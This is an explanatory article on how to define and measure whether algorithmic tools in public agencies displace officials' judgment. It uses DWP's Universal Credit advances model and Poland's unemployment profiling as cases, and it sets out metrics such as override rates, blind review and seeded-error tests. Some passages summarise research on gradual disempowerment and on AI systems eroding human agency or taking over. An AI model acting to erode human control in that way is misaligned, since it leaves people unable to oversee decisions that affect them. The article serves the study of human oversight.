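# Does algorithmic decision-making in public agencies reduce human deliberation? How the displacement of judgment is defined and measured

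## What counts as displacing an official's judgment

Algorithmic decision-making in public agencies is the use of software to make, recommend or draft decisions about individual people, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, a defendant waits for trial in jail, or a social worker visits a family. The software ranges from scoring rules that a clerk could work out on paper to machine-learning models and generative AI that summarises files and writes drafts. Agencies often keep an official in the process and say that the official decides. Critics reply that the official may only be approving a decision the software has already made.

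### One benefit claim from start to finish

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the software that screens the requests. Before it had such software, DWP required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff checked their circumstances before paying any advance, according to a transparency record of the same name that DWP published in December 2025.

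Suppose a woman asks the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance. Her claim data goes in real time to a model trained on the outcomes of past requests, which estimates the probability that her request is fraudulent. DWP staff then review the requests that score above a threshold, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers.

If she scores below it and no other fraud control picks her out, the money usually goes out the same day and no official looks at the request, although DWP sends a random sample of low-risk requests to staff as a check. In the fairness assessment, DWP describes unflagged requests as "approved automatically", but in the later record it says that "All payment decisions are made by a human". These statements cannot both be literally true. DWP probably means that a human decides the requests that the model refers, and so makes every refusal that starts with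 the model.

If she scores above the threshold, her request goes to an employee, who looks at the available information and approves or declines it. A person has the most power over the result at this step, and DWP has taken steps to protect the employee's judgment. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that a model made the referral. Low-risk cases are mixed in, so a referral is not proof of suspicion. The arrangement comes close to blind review, in which an official judges a case before seeing the algorithm's recommendation or without seeing it.

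Some evidence suggests that officials do more than confirm referrals. DWP found that the model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but officials refused the older group's referred requests at only 0.58 times the younger group's rate. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, and about equally likely to be refused after a referral. If officials had refused every referred request, the refusal ratio would be exactly 1 for every group, so the 0.58 ratio shows that they did not. The ratios don't measure how long officials spent on a file or how hard they thought about it.

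The claimant is then notified of the decision. If the official approves, she typically gets her money a day later than she otherwise would have. If the official declines, she can ask again, and her underlying Universal Credit claim continues. She can also appeal "as standard", according to DWP, which has no separate process for cases that the model picked. An appeal gives another person the chance to reverse the refusal, but it is a poor way to challenge the selection because she has little means of knowing about it. Hiding the score protects the official's judgment, but an official who does not know that a model made the referral cannot tell her so. DWP's privacy policy warns claimants in general terms that it may process their data with artificial intelligence, but does not tell her that it happened in her case.

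DWP is now testing another model to pick existing Universal Credit claims for review, and again says that staff will make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, November 2026).

### The vocabulary

"Staff make the decisions" can describe several different situations, which a few definitions help to distinguish. A *recommendation* is any algorithmic output that reaches an official, whether a score, a category, a proposed action or a draft. The DWP referral is a minimal recommendation, amounting to "look at this case".

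*Deliberation* means weighing the facts and reasons of a case while able to reach a different result. An official who reads the whole file but must issue the result on the screen is not deliberating, and neither is one who could reject that result but approves it without reading the file.

*Discretion* is the freedom that law and organisation leave an official to choose between outcomes. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, surveyed the word's uses in law and other disciplines and called it a "multi-faceted concept". In the narrow sense used here, discretion belongs to the post, and the person in the post may or may not deliberate when using it.

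*Deference* means following a recommendation that one would have rejected after judging the case unaided. An official who agrees with the software is not deferring, even if she agrees every time. Deference is hard to observe because it depends on a judgment that the official never made. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence. Other causes include a caseload that leaves four minutes per file, a manager who wants written reasons only when staff disagree with the tool, and a well-founded belief that the tool is usually right. *Selective adherence* is following advice more readily when it matches one's existing beliefs or stereotypes, so an official might defer about some claimants and not others.

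For *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow interviewed public officials about whether they ignored their algorithmic tools, deferred to them, or combined them with their own judgment. Combining was the most common, ignoring came next, and deference was rare. Interviews probably undercount deference, because officials who defer without noticing can't report it. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that deference is the normal case.

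The phrase "agency displacement" has no settled academic definition. *Memetic Capture* (2026) applies "displacement" to culture, where AI systems produce works that people used to produce, select which works reach an audience, and replace people as conversation partners. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), a paper on military targeting, is closer to the concern about public agencies. In that paper, to displace a human is "to render their judgment insignificant relative to the outcome".

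A working definition for public agencies can follow the military one closely. *Displacement of judgment*, or agency displacement, is the loss of an official's real influence over a decision because an algorithm's output settles it. The test is whether the result would have been different if the official had formed a different view of the case. An official who accepts all of a hundred recommendations may have lost all influence, or may have checked each one and found it sound, so the acceptance rate alone is not enough to identify displacement.

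### Four forms of displacement

An agency displaces an official's judgment most plainly when it removes the human step. Nobody at DWP looks at most low-risk requests for an advance, so no official's judgment can affect those decisions.

In another form of displacement, an official still signs off on the decision but defers to the software's judgment. Outsiders find this hard to detect because the paperwork looks the same as it would after a careful review.

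An official can also deliberate properly over a set of options or facts that an algorithm has already narrowed. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, call this "agenda control" and treat it as one of three pathways, alongside humans dropping out of decision-making roles and AI systems gaining decision-making power of their own. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by RAND, the American research institute where both work, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three because people never learn of the options that the system left out. For example, if a generative tool's summary of a case file omits a doctor's letter, an official who relies on the summary may reason well but never consider the letter. The advances model instead narrows the set of cases. An official can refuse only a request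 that arrives, so the software limits who can be refused.

Finally, judgment can move to the people who design the system. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described this shift long before the current tools. The designers of the advances model chose which claim characteristics go into it and how high a score triggers a referral. Those choices reflect a judgment about how many honest claimants should wait an extra day so that DWP can catch one dishonest one. The designers made that judgment once, for everybody, without considering any particular claimant. Outsiders cannot examine most of that judgment because DWP has withheld the model's architecture and datasets under freedom-of-information law.

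One request can involve several of these forms at once, and a remedy for one may not address another. For example, hiding the risk score is a sensible way to guard against officials deferring to it, but it doesn't change which requests reach them or where the threshold is set.

### Why displacement is neither error nor automation

A tool can displace an official's judgment whether it makes decisions better or worse. In an invented example, an official working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right and a tool gets 90 right. Both are right in 75 cases and both are wrong in 5. They disagree in the other 20, where the tool is right in 15 and the official in 5. If the official always follows the tool, she defers in those 20 cases, gains 15 correct decisions and loses 5, and ends up with 90. Her judgment no longer affects the outcomes, but the decisions have improved. If she were right in 90 cases and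 the tool in 80, the same deference would make the decisions worse. Separate evidence is therefore needed to establish whether officials defer and whether they should.

Displacement can, however, make errors harder to find. DWP counts a referral as correct when the official refuses payment, and by that measure it reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. This figure is meaningful only if officials judge independently of the model. If they began refusing requests because the model had flagged them, its measured success would rise even though it had not improved. Since DWP trains the model on past outcomes, the next version would also be trained on those refusals. The blind element in the process therefore helps keep the measurement valid, in addition to protecting the claimant.

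The amount of deliberation that an automated system can displace depends on how much the decision needs. For example, the largest advance that a claimant can receive equals her first estimated payment. Once DWP has that estimate, working out the cap is arithmetic, and software that does it displaces no real judgment. Much of benefits law is similar. Where a statute fixes the entitlement and nobody disputes the facts, weighing the case could only introduce error. But the facts are often disputed. Deciding whether two people live together as a couple, or whether a claimant has misdescribed her circumstances, can take real judgment even when the rule that follows is rigid.

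### Why deliberation might matter apart from accuracy

There are several arguments that people can lose something when a tool displaces officials, even if the tool is more accurate. In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham use cases from criminal sentencing and teacher evaluation to argue that algorithmic decisions can conflict with people's agency and autonomy in ways that are missed by the usual focus on bias and harm. Part of their concern is individual treatment. The 58-year-old's score reflects how requests like hers turned out, and she may reasonably want someone to look at her own circumstances, even if doing so does not improve decisions on average. One reply is that officials generalise too, often from less evidence, and that a tired official's individual attention may not be worth much.

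Reasons are a stronger ground. A claimant can answer "Your bank statement does not match the address you gave," but not a probability of fraud. Deliberation tends to produce reasons that a claimant can answer as a by-product. But an official can also write a plausible explanation for a result the software had already determined, so a file full of reasons is weak evidence that anyone deliberated.

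The argument from responsibility concerns who answers for a mistake. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) proposes that agencies keep clear and just lines of human accountability and ensure that staff who work with AI can verify that it functions correctly. If an official signs a decision that she had no practical way to change, the agency meets neither condition, because she is blamed for something she could not control.

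These arguments have much more force when the state refuses, accuses or detains someone than when it grants a request. Few people would insist that an official deliberate before DWP pays an honest claimant on the day she asks.

### Calls to measure human influence

Some of the interest in measuring displaced judgment comes from people whose worries about AI extend far beyond benefits offices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the piecemeal adoption of AI could erode human influence over economies, cultures and states without any system ever seizing power. In the paper's account, states stay tied to human interests partly because the officials who staff them apply the law with discretion and can refuse orders. The paper calls for metrics of human influence and suggests three kinds for politics: the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether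 humans can understand it; the role of AI systems in legal processes, policy formation and the security apparatus; and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

These measures apply to a whole state and do not show whether an individual official's judgment has been displaced. The role of AI in legal processes comes closest, but an agency could use AI in every case and have officials who deliberate better as a result. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence as an open research question.

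Fifteen months later, Moon and Boudreaux still wrote that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for the erosion of human decision-making. Their own proposal borrows from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They look for decisive coalitions, meaning groups whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome, and track how large the smallest ones are and how many of their members are human. On one reading of the advances system, a low score alone can settle a payment when no other control intervenes, while a refusal that begins with the model also needs an official. The proposal captures this asymmetry, which is lost in the phrase "a human decides", but it does not capture deference, because an official who always follows the referral still counts as a member of the coalition. Measuring deference requires knowing how officials use the power they formally hold. In the RAND interview,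 Boudreaux suggests some simpler things to track over time, including how often humans override an AI recommendation and how much time they have to decide.

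## How the indicators are calculated and what they cannot show alone

Boudreaux suggests tracking overrides and decision times, which are easy to count. Case-management software often records who opened a file, when they opened it and what they decided, so an agency could publish both figures without running an experiment. But neither figure shows what officials would have decided without the software, so an office that weighs every case can report the same numbers as one that accepts nearly all of the software's recommendations with little scrutiny.

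### Four indicators and the records behind them

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | What the log must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review rate | Outputs that a person examined before they took effect | All outputs, including those that nobody saw | Every output, when it took effect, and when anyone examined it |
| Override rate | Reviewed recommendations that the official did not follow | All reviewed recommendations | The original recommendation, the final decision, and a rule for what counts as following |
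| Decision time (average) | Total time between opening and deciding, over all decided cases | Number of decided cases | Times of opening, pausing, reopening and deciding |
| Explainability gap | Decisions for which the agency cannot give the case-specific reasons that produced the result | All decisions that an auditor asked it to explain | Input data as it stood, software version, output, and the official's reasons as written at the time |

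The denominator of the review rate is easy to get wrong. Suppose software screens 1,000 requests, pays 900 without review and refers 100 to officials, who look at every one. The review rate is 10%, but an agency that logs only the referred cases will report 100%. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on how competent the reviewers are.

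Checks made after a decision don't belong in the numerator. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces data protection rules in EU institutions, accepts in its briefing on human oversight (EDPS, 2025) that agencies with high volumes may have to review only a sample. But it warns that harm may already have happened by the time a sample uncovers it, and that people outside the sample get no such check.

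Reviewers can also reach a high review rate by checking each case only superficially. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every one anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated score. The click would be logged as a human action, but the ICO doesn't regard it as meaningful involvement.

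Calculating an override rate requires a rule for what counts as following the tool. If the tool recommends "refuse" and the official approves the payment, she has overridden it. If it displays a risk score of 14 out of 20, nobody can tell whether she followed it until the agency specifies which action goes with that score. Drafts are even harder to classify, because an official who rewrites nine letters in ten to make them more polite may never have changed a decision.

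*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a specification for recording joint work by people and AI agents, stores the agent's draft, the person's final version and the reason for the change as separate items. It also marks whether the person kept the underlying decision. An agency could then count refining overrides, which change the wording of a decision, separately from substituting overrides, which change the decision itself. Only substituting overrides are evidence that the official's view of the case altered the result.

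To measure the explainability gap, an auditor has to pick decisions at random, ask the agency why each came out as it did, and judge the answers, because logs alone don't show it. The auditor would accept "Your tenancy ended in March and you claimed rent for April" as an explanation, but not "The model gave you 0.81." *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models in software security, proposes a simpler check, searching decision records for missing fields. This finds the worst cases but misses records in which an official has filled every field with boilerplate.

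A large gap is a warning about review as well as about fairness to the claimant. The Information Commissioner's Office's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* points out that a system too complex to explain may also be too complex for a person to review. A small gap is much weaker evidence, because software that applies a simple rule can give exact reasons for every decision without any official taking part. Human judgment, by contrast, can be hard to put into words. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that it is sometimes only a feeling.

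Explanations can even increase deference. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short vignettes. When the clinicians saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices were significantly less accurate.

### What a decision time leaves out

Suppose an official decides 90 cases in 1 minute each and 10 cases in 50 minutes each, an average of 5.9 minutes per case. If a competent reader needs 4 minutes to read a typical file, her average appears long enough, but she decided 90 of the cases faster than she could have read them.

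The median, 1 minute, describes the typical case better but doesn't show the ten that got close attention. Publishing the whole distribution would be more useful, as would publishing the share of cases that officials decided in less time than it takes to read the file. An agency can measure that reading time before the tool goes live, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends testing how long assessors need. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the median review time with the time the workflow allows. If a competent reviewer needs longer than the workflow allows, even a diligent one can't review the case properly.

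The clock that times each case is unreliable. It misses the time an official spends thinking about the case away from her desk, phoning a landlord, reading a paper file or asking a colleague. It also counts her lunch break if she leaves the case open. The agency can stop the clock after a few minutes without mouse or keyboard activity, but then it also stops while someone reads a long medical letter. When a typical case takes a minute, these errors can be larger than the time being measured.

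Review time, even when measured accurately, does not show what an official examined. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes a test of this distinction, but it used an AI model as the reviewer, and the paper warns that the results are not direct evidence about people. The model checked financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure, by looking up lines in company accounts. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. In a related comparison, the model corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it opened a line that exposed the error. More effort helped because it made the model more likely to reach the right line. If officials behave similarly, a record of which documents they opened would be more useful than a record of how long they spent.

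Decision time is an ambiguous measure of deliberation. An experienced official may decide an easy claim correctly in 40 seconds, and a long decision time may be due to a slow computer. The measure is most useful for ruling out deliberation, in cases where the time was too short for anyone to have read the file.

### Two offices with twenty overrides each

Let *d* be the share of cases in which officials, judging unaided, would disagree with the recommendation. Let *c* be the share of those disagreements on which they act. Assume for now that nobody overrides advice they would have agreed with. Then:

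- override rate = *d* × *c*
- displacement of judgment through deference = *d* × (1 − *c*)

Now take two offices that each review 1,000 recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which officials would disagree (*d*) | 2% | 20% |
| Share of disagreements they act on (*c*) | 100% | 10% |
| Cases in which they would disagree | 20 | 200 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Cases in which they defer | 0 | 180 |

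Offices A and B both report an override rate of 2%. When officials' judgment differs from the software's, those in office A always act on their own judgment, while those in office B abandon theirs nine times out of ten.

The two formulas add up to *d*, so displacement equals *d* minus the override rate. The log gives the override rate but not *d*, so an agency with a 2% override rate could have a displacement rate anywhere from 0 to 98%. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to EDPS. By the same arithmetic, officers may have deferred in none of those cases or in all of them. EDPS is rightly cautious, saying that the figure raises questions about whether officers' judgment was autonomous.

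Trends are no easier to interpret. If the override rate falls from 5% to 2% after a software update, the software may have improved, giving officials less to disagree with, or officials may have stopped questioning its recommendations because their caseloads rose.

An agency can learn somewhat more if it knows how often the tool is wrong. Suppose it is wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases. Since officials in each office made only 20 overrides, at least 80 wrong recommendations got through. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes this comparison a rule, stating that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That conclusion is unwarranted for small numbers of recommendations, because at an error rate of 1%, a batch of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no errors. Even over larger numbers, an official who lets errors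 through may be reviewing carefully and making the same mistakes as the tool, rather than deferring to it.

The assumption behind the formulas can also fail. Some officials may override advice that matches their own judgment, because they distrust the software or because a manager wants more overrides. If officials in office B did this in 1% of the 800 cases where they agreed with the advice, overrides would rise from 20 to 28. The office would look more independent, although its officials would still be deferring in 180 cases.

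The formula for displacement also gives an upper limit. An official who would have approved a claim may see that the tool recommends refusal, recheck the file and find a bank statement she had overlooked. If she then follows the recommendation, which she would have rejected unaided, she counts among the 180, even though she weighed the facts and could have decided otherwise. The formula does not distinguish her from a colleague who accepted the recommendation without thinking about it. It also omits judgment that an agency displaces by removing the human step, narrowing the options or fixing a threshold in advance.

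### Weight of advice

Researchers who study how people use advice have a measure that deals with *c* directly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces it to experiments in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. For decisions on a numerical scale, the weight of advice is:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

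Suppose an official thinks a disabled man needs 20 hours of home care a week. The tool recommends 12, and she settles on 14. The weight is (14 − 20) / (12 − 20), or 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way from her own estimate to the tool's. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

The formula is undefined when the official and the tool start from the same number, because it divides by zero. Such a case holds no information about deference anyway. Near-agreement is a bigger problem because it can make a trivial change look like extreme reliance. If an official starts at 12.5 hours, the tool recommends 12 and she ends at 11.5, the weight is 2. Averages can also mislead, because an office where half the officials have a weight of 0 and half have a weight of 1 has the same mean as an office where everyone always splits the difference.

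For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent is the switch fraction, or how often people change their first answer to match the advice. If analysts count only the cases where the person and the tool first disagreed, the switch fraction equals 1 − *c*, which would be 0% in office A and 90% in office B.

Both measures need a judgment that the official recorded before seeing the advice, but most workflows don't include this step. The measures also describe how much the advice influenced the official without showing whether that influence was justified. A weight of 0.75 may be sensible or reckless, depending on how well the tool estimates care needs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, therefore uses a stricter definition, in which people rely on advice appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.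 By this definition, users who accept everything from an accurate system may get good results, but they are only complying with it.

### Blind review

Blind review is the most direct way to estimate *d*. If an official records a decision before she sees the recommendation, that first decision shows whether she disagrees, and her final one shows whether she acts on the disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method where its data include people's first answers. Among cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, it calculates how often the person switched, separately for correct and incorrect advice.

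A blind review of 200 cases in each office would be enough to show that the two offices differ despite their identical override rates. Officials would disagree with the software about 40 times in office B and about 4 times in office A. The 95% intervals for the disagreement rates would be roughly 15% to 26% in office B and 1% to 5% in office A.

Having officials judge cases without first seeing the tool's recommendation takes time, because they must form a complete view of every sampled case, which is the work many agencies bought the software to avoid. EDPS suggests asking for a prior decision only in tasks that are not time-sensitive. Withholding the recommendation altogether also raises an ethical problem, since a claimant may lose out if the tool would have detected something in her favour. Showing officials the recommendation after their first judgment mostly removes that problem.

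Blind review has some less obvious weaknesses. An official who knows she will soon see the tool's recommendation may put less effort into her first judgment. Or, having recorded that judgment, she may stick to it more than she would in ordinary work, so that the test understates deference. Years of working with the tool may also have taught her to imitate it, in which case she will rarely disagree with it even when she can't see its recommendation, and *d* will be misleadingly small. Hiding the recommendation also doesn't restore facts that a generative summary left out.

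Some agencies might prefer, for convenience, to have a different official make the blind judgment. But two officials often disagree even without software, so part of the difference between their judgments would be ordinary human inconsistency. The agency can measure that part by giving some files to two blind reviewers.

### Seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test shows officials recommendations that the agency knows are wrong and counts how many they catch. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which, as EDPS describes it, inserts fictional threat items into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority proposes recurring "mystery-shopping" exercises in which an organisation feeds assessors misleading data or outputs. A similar test once happened by accident in American child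 protection, when a tool showed call screeners wrong risk scores.

Suppose that reviewers in one office catch 45 of 50 seeded errors and reviewers in another catch 5 of 50. The 95% intervals are about 79–96% and 4–21%, so far apart that chance is not a plausible explanation, even with only 50 cases per office. The same method is much weaker for judging individuals. The interval is about 60–98% for an official who catches 9 of 10 errors and about 40–89% for one who catches 7 of 10. These intervals overlap too much for a manager to rank the two officials.

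Officials who catch few errors may be deferring to the recommendation, but they may also lack the skill to see the mistake, or the file may not contain the evidence. The agency can test this by giving comparable officials the same files without a recommendation. If they decide 46 of the 50 correctly, and officials who see the wrong recommendation decide only 5 correctly, the recommendation caused the difference. If the unaided group also decides only 6 correctly, the problem is the officials' training or the evidence in the files.

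To seed test errors, someone has to write plausible ones, establish the right answers, and make sure that no seeded recommendation reaches a real claimant's payment or record. A fictional knife disappears from an X-ray image when the screener responds, but a false fraud marker can spread through several databases, so invented claimants are safer than altered real cases. Staff should know that tests take place, though not when, because secret testing is deceptive and can damage trust once it comes out. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) limits planted anomalies to situations where they will not harm individuals or operators' performance.

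The test measures only the kinds of error that its designers thought to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the 7 they all missed were omissions, where information had been removed from the paper. Human officials may have other weaknesses, but a missing fact is easy for anyone to overlook, and in benefits work it may be the fact that matters. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

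The frequency of seeded errors also affects the results, because officials tend to be less vigilant when errors are rare. If 1 case in 20 contains a seeded error while the tool normally errs in 1 case in 200, officials will be more alert during the test than they usually are. They may also learn to recognise the seeded cases, or check more carefully when they suspect they are being watched. Over time, monitoring can have what the Dutch Data Protection Authority calls a "chilling effect", making assessors less willing to question the algorithm openly.

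Despite these problems, a measured catch rate would be better than the guess often used in its place. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on SNAP, the American food benefit, and assumes that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags. If they correct 60% instead, only 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target with AI-only review, and 24 reach it when ordinary review continues alongside. The policy conclusion therefore depends partly on how well people respond to a flag, which a seeded test could measure.

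### Randomised access to the tool

An agency can also randomly choose which cases, officials or offices get the tool, then compare the decisions. The control group, which does not get the tool, shows what would have happened without it. A trial of risk scores for American judges used this design.

*Beyond AI advice* shows how to calculate an acceptance rate from such a comparison when nobody recorded a first judgment. The share of the control group that disagrees with a recommendation is the maximum possible shift toward it. Suppose 30% of officials without the tool would reject a recommendation, but only 12% of those who see it do. The tool has reduced rejections by 18 points out of a possible 30, an acceptance rate of 60%. In the notation used for the two offices, *d* is 30% and *c* is 40%.

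Officials in such a trial don't have to write down a judgment they will soon revise, so the work stays close to normal. The design also measures the tool's effect on outcomes, which is what the claimant cares about, and it can compare tools. EDPS reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some saw recommendations and others did not, and the researchers used one system designed to reduce bias and one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

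Detecting small effects requires many cases. An agency that wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 12% would need about 3,800 cases in each group and would have to run two workflows for months.

The ethical objection is that a lottery would put claimants with the same needs through different processes. This objection is strongest when the agency already has good reason to think one process is better. When it does not know, giving everybody an untested tool exposes more people to the same uncertainty and teaches the agency less. Either way, the agency needs legal authority for the experiment and a way to stop early if one group is suffering.

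The result is an average, so if the tool pulls some officials towards its recommendation and pushes others away, the movements can cancel, and the agency may conclude that the tool had no effect. The comparison cannot show in which particular decisions someone deferred. It is also unreliable if officials carry habits from one group to the other. An official who has seen 500 scores may start scoring people in her head, so an agency that randomises case by case will understate the effect. Randomising whole offices avoids this but leaves far fewer units to compare.

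### Audits of accepted recommendations

The cheapest of these designs uses cases that are already closed. The agency draws a random sample of accepted recommendations and asks an independent reviewer, who sees neither the recommendation nor the decision, to decide each case again. Office B accepted 980 recommendations, including 180 that its officials would have disagreed with if they had decided the cases unaided. If the reviewer judged the cases as those officials would have, a sample of 100 would turn up about 18 such disagreements in office B and none in office A.

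The sample has to come from the agreements, because that is where deference occurs. Agencies often pay more attention to overrides. The EDPS checklist calls for recording and analysing every override, and for separately auditing a sample of decision logs, for example 10% of the total. An organisation that did only the override analysis would examine office B's 20 independent decisions and none of its 180 agreements.

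When a colleague audits a case and disagrees with the recommendation an official accepted, the official may have deferred to it, or she may have weighed the case and reached a different conclusion from the auditor's. The file may not show which, because she may have met the claimant or heard an explanation by phone that she did not write down. An audit therefore produces a list of cases to ask about, and the agency should hesitate to call all of them deference.

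If an audit finds that a family wrongly lost its benefit, the agency must reopen the case. The audit also exposes the claimant's private information to another person. But unlike a seeded test, an audit of past cases cannot change how officials behaved, provided they did not expect an audit.

### Why more overrides need not be better

Some experimental results suggest caution in treating a rising override rate as a sign of independence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was correct in 75% of trials, and they overrode it in 30.5%. They overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and correct advice in 20.8%. They made the appropriate choice in about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

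Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, gives a way to describe what went wrong. It treats checking as a task with two kinds of success. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of sound recommendations that she rejects. In the experiment, *H* was about 39% (9.7 out of 25) and *F* about 28% (20.8 out of 75). Two further quantities follow from these:

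- sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- threshold = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity is the ability to tell bad advice from good, and zero means no ability. The threshold is how much evidence of a mistake the person wants before she rejects the advice. The participants' sensitivity is about 0.3, only slightly better than overriding at random.

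When the experimenters gave participants separate advice for each type of input, along with explanations, appropriate choices rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. The increase came from participants following the AI more often, which helped because it was usually right. They had not become better at spotting flawed advice. These percentages don't carry over to public agencies, because the participants were not officials deciding real claims and public software may be wrong much more or less often than the experiment's one time in four. But in any setting, people could override advice often without doing so in the right cases.

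A made-up example shows how far the two can differ. A tool issues 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and officials have a sensitivity of 1, considerably better than in the experiment.

| | Wrong advice caught | Sound advice rejected | Total overrides | Mistaken decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| High threshold | 50 | 143 | 193 | 193 |
| Low threshold | 69 | 278 | 347 | 309 |

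Officials who become more suspicious catch more errors but make more mistakes overall, because there are nine times as many sound recommendations to reject by accident as wrong ones to catch. However, the ranking depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, accepting everything causes 1,000 units of harm, the high threshold 643 and the low threshold 588, so the most suspicious policy is best. An agency that uses a tool to refuse subsistence payments might reasonably want officials to override it more often than accuracy alone would justify.

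Counts of mistakes can hide differences in the kind of mistake. For example, two offices may each make 20 errors, one by wrongly paying people and the other by wrongly refusing them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers should look beyond overall performance to the thresholds that an AI system encourages, because people with equal scores can make different errors.

In a seeded-error test, a reviewer who rejects every recommendation will catch 50 planted errors out of 50. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, notes that scoring only hits "rewards suspicion" and recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. A benefits office could include a correct refusal for a claimant who seems obviously eligible. The paper also gives a correction for small tests, where a perfect score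 would make the sensitivity infinite. It adds half a hit to the number of errors caught and one to the number planted, so 5 out of 5 counts as 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

Low sensitivity is not necessarily the official's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, starts with whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely. An official who sees only a score and a three-line summary may be unable to tell a sound recommendation from a wrong one. Telling her to be more critical would lower her threshold for overriding the tool without improving her sensitivity. Many justified overrides point to a defect in the tool. The EDPS checklist says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in production until it is fixed.

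Most of the research behind these methods comes from settings much simpler than a welfare office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that work on oversight is either conceptual or confined largely to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks with proxy measures. Those tasks usually have known correct answers. Hits and false alarms make sense for a miscalculated income, where an auditor can establish the right figure, but less sense when officials have to decide whether two people live together as a couple and careful reviewers disagree. An agency could use the majority view of several blind reviewers as a provisional answer, but if they split three to two, it is unclear whether an official who departs from the tool has caught an error or rejected sound advice.

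## Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in almost 350 Polish towns and cities used a tool that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Poland's labour ministry found that staff overrode the tool in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Researchers later surveyed the staff who worked with it, which provides an unusual chance to check a low override rate against other evidence.

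### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

Anyone who registered as unemployed had to go through profiling, because refusing meant losing unemployed status and the public health insurance that came with it. The software filled in eight of the questionnaire's 24 answers, such as age, sex, education and time out of work, from the job centre's records. A client counsellor at the job centre asked the other 16 questions in an interview and entered the answers.

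Counsellors asked questions that sounded open but recorded the answers from fixed lists. The question about what made it hard to take up work had 22 possible answers, and the ministry advised counsellors not to show the list to the interviewee. Homelessness and a criminal record were not on it, although people often mentioned them. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points. The software added the points into two scores, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for readiness to work, and used fixed boundaries to propose a profile.

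| Profile | Position on the scores | Help available | Share of the unemployed, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Closest to a job | Job placement, and other services in justified cases | About 2% |
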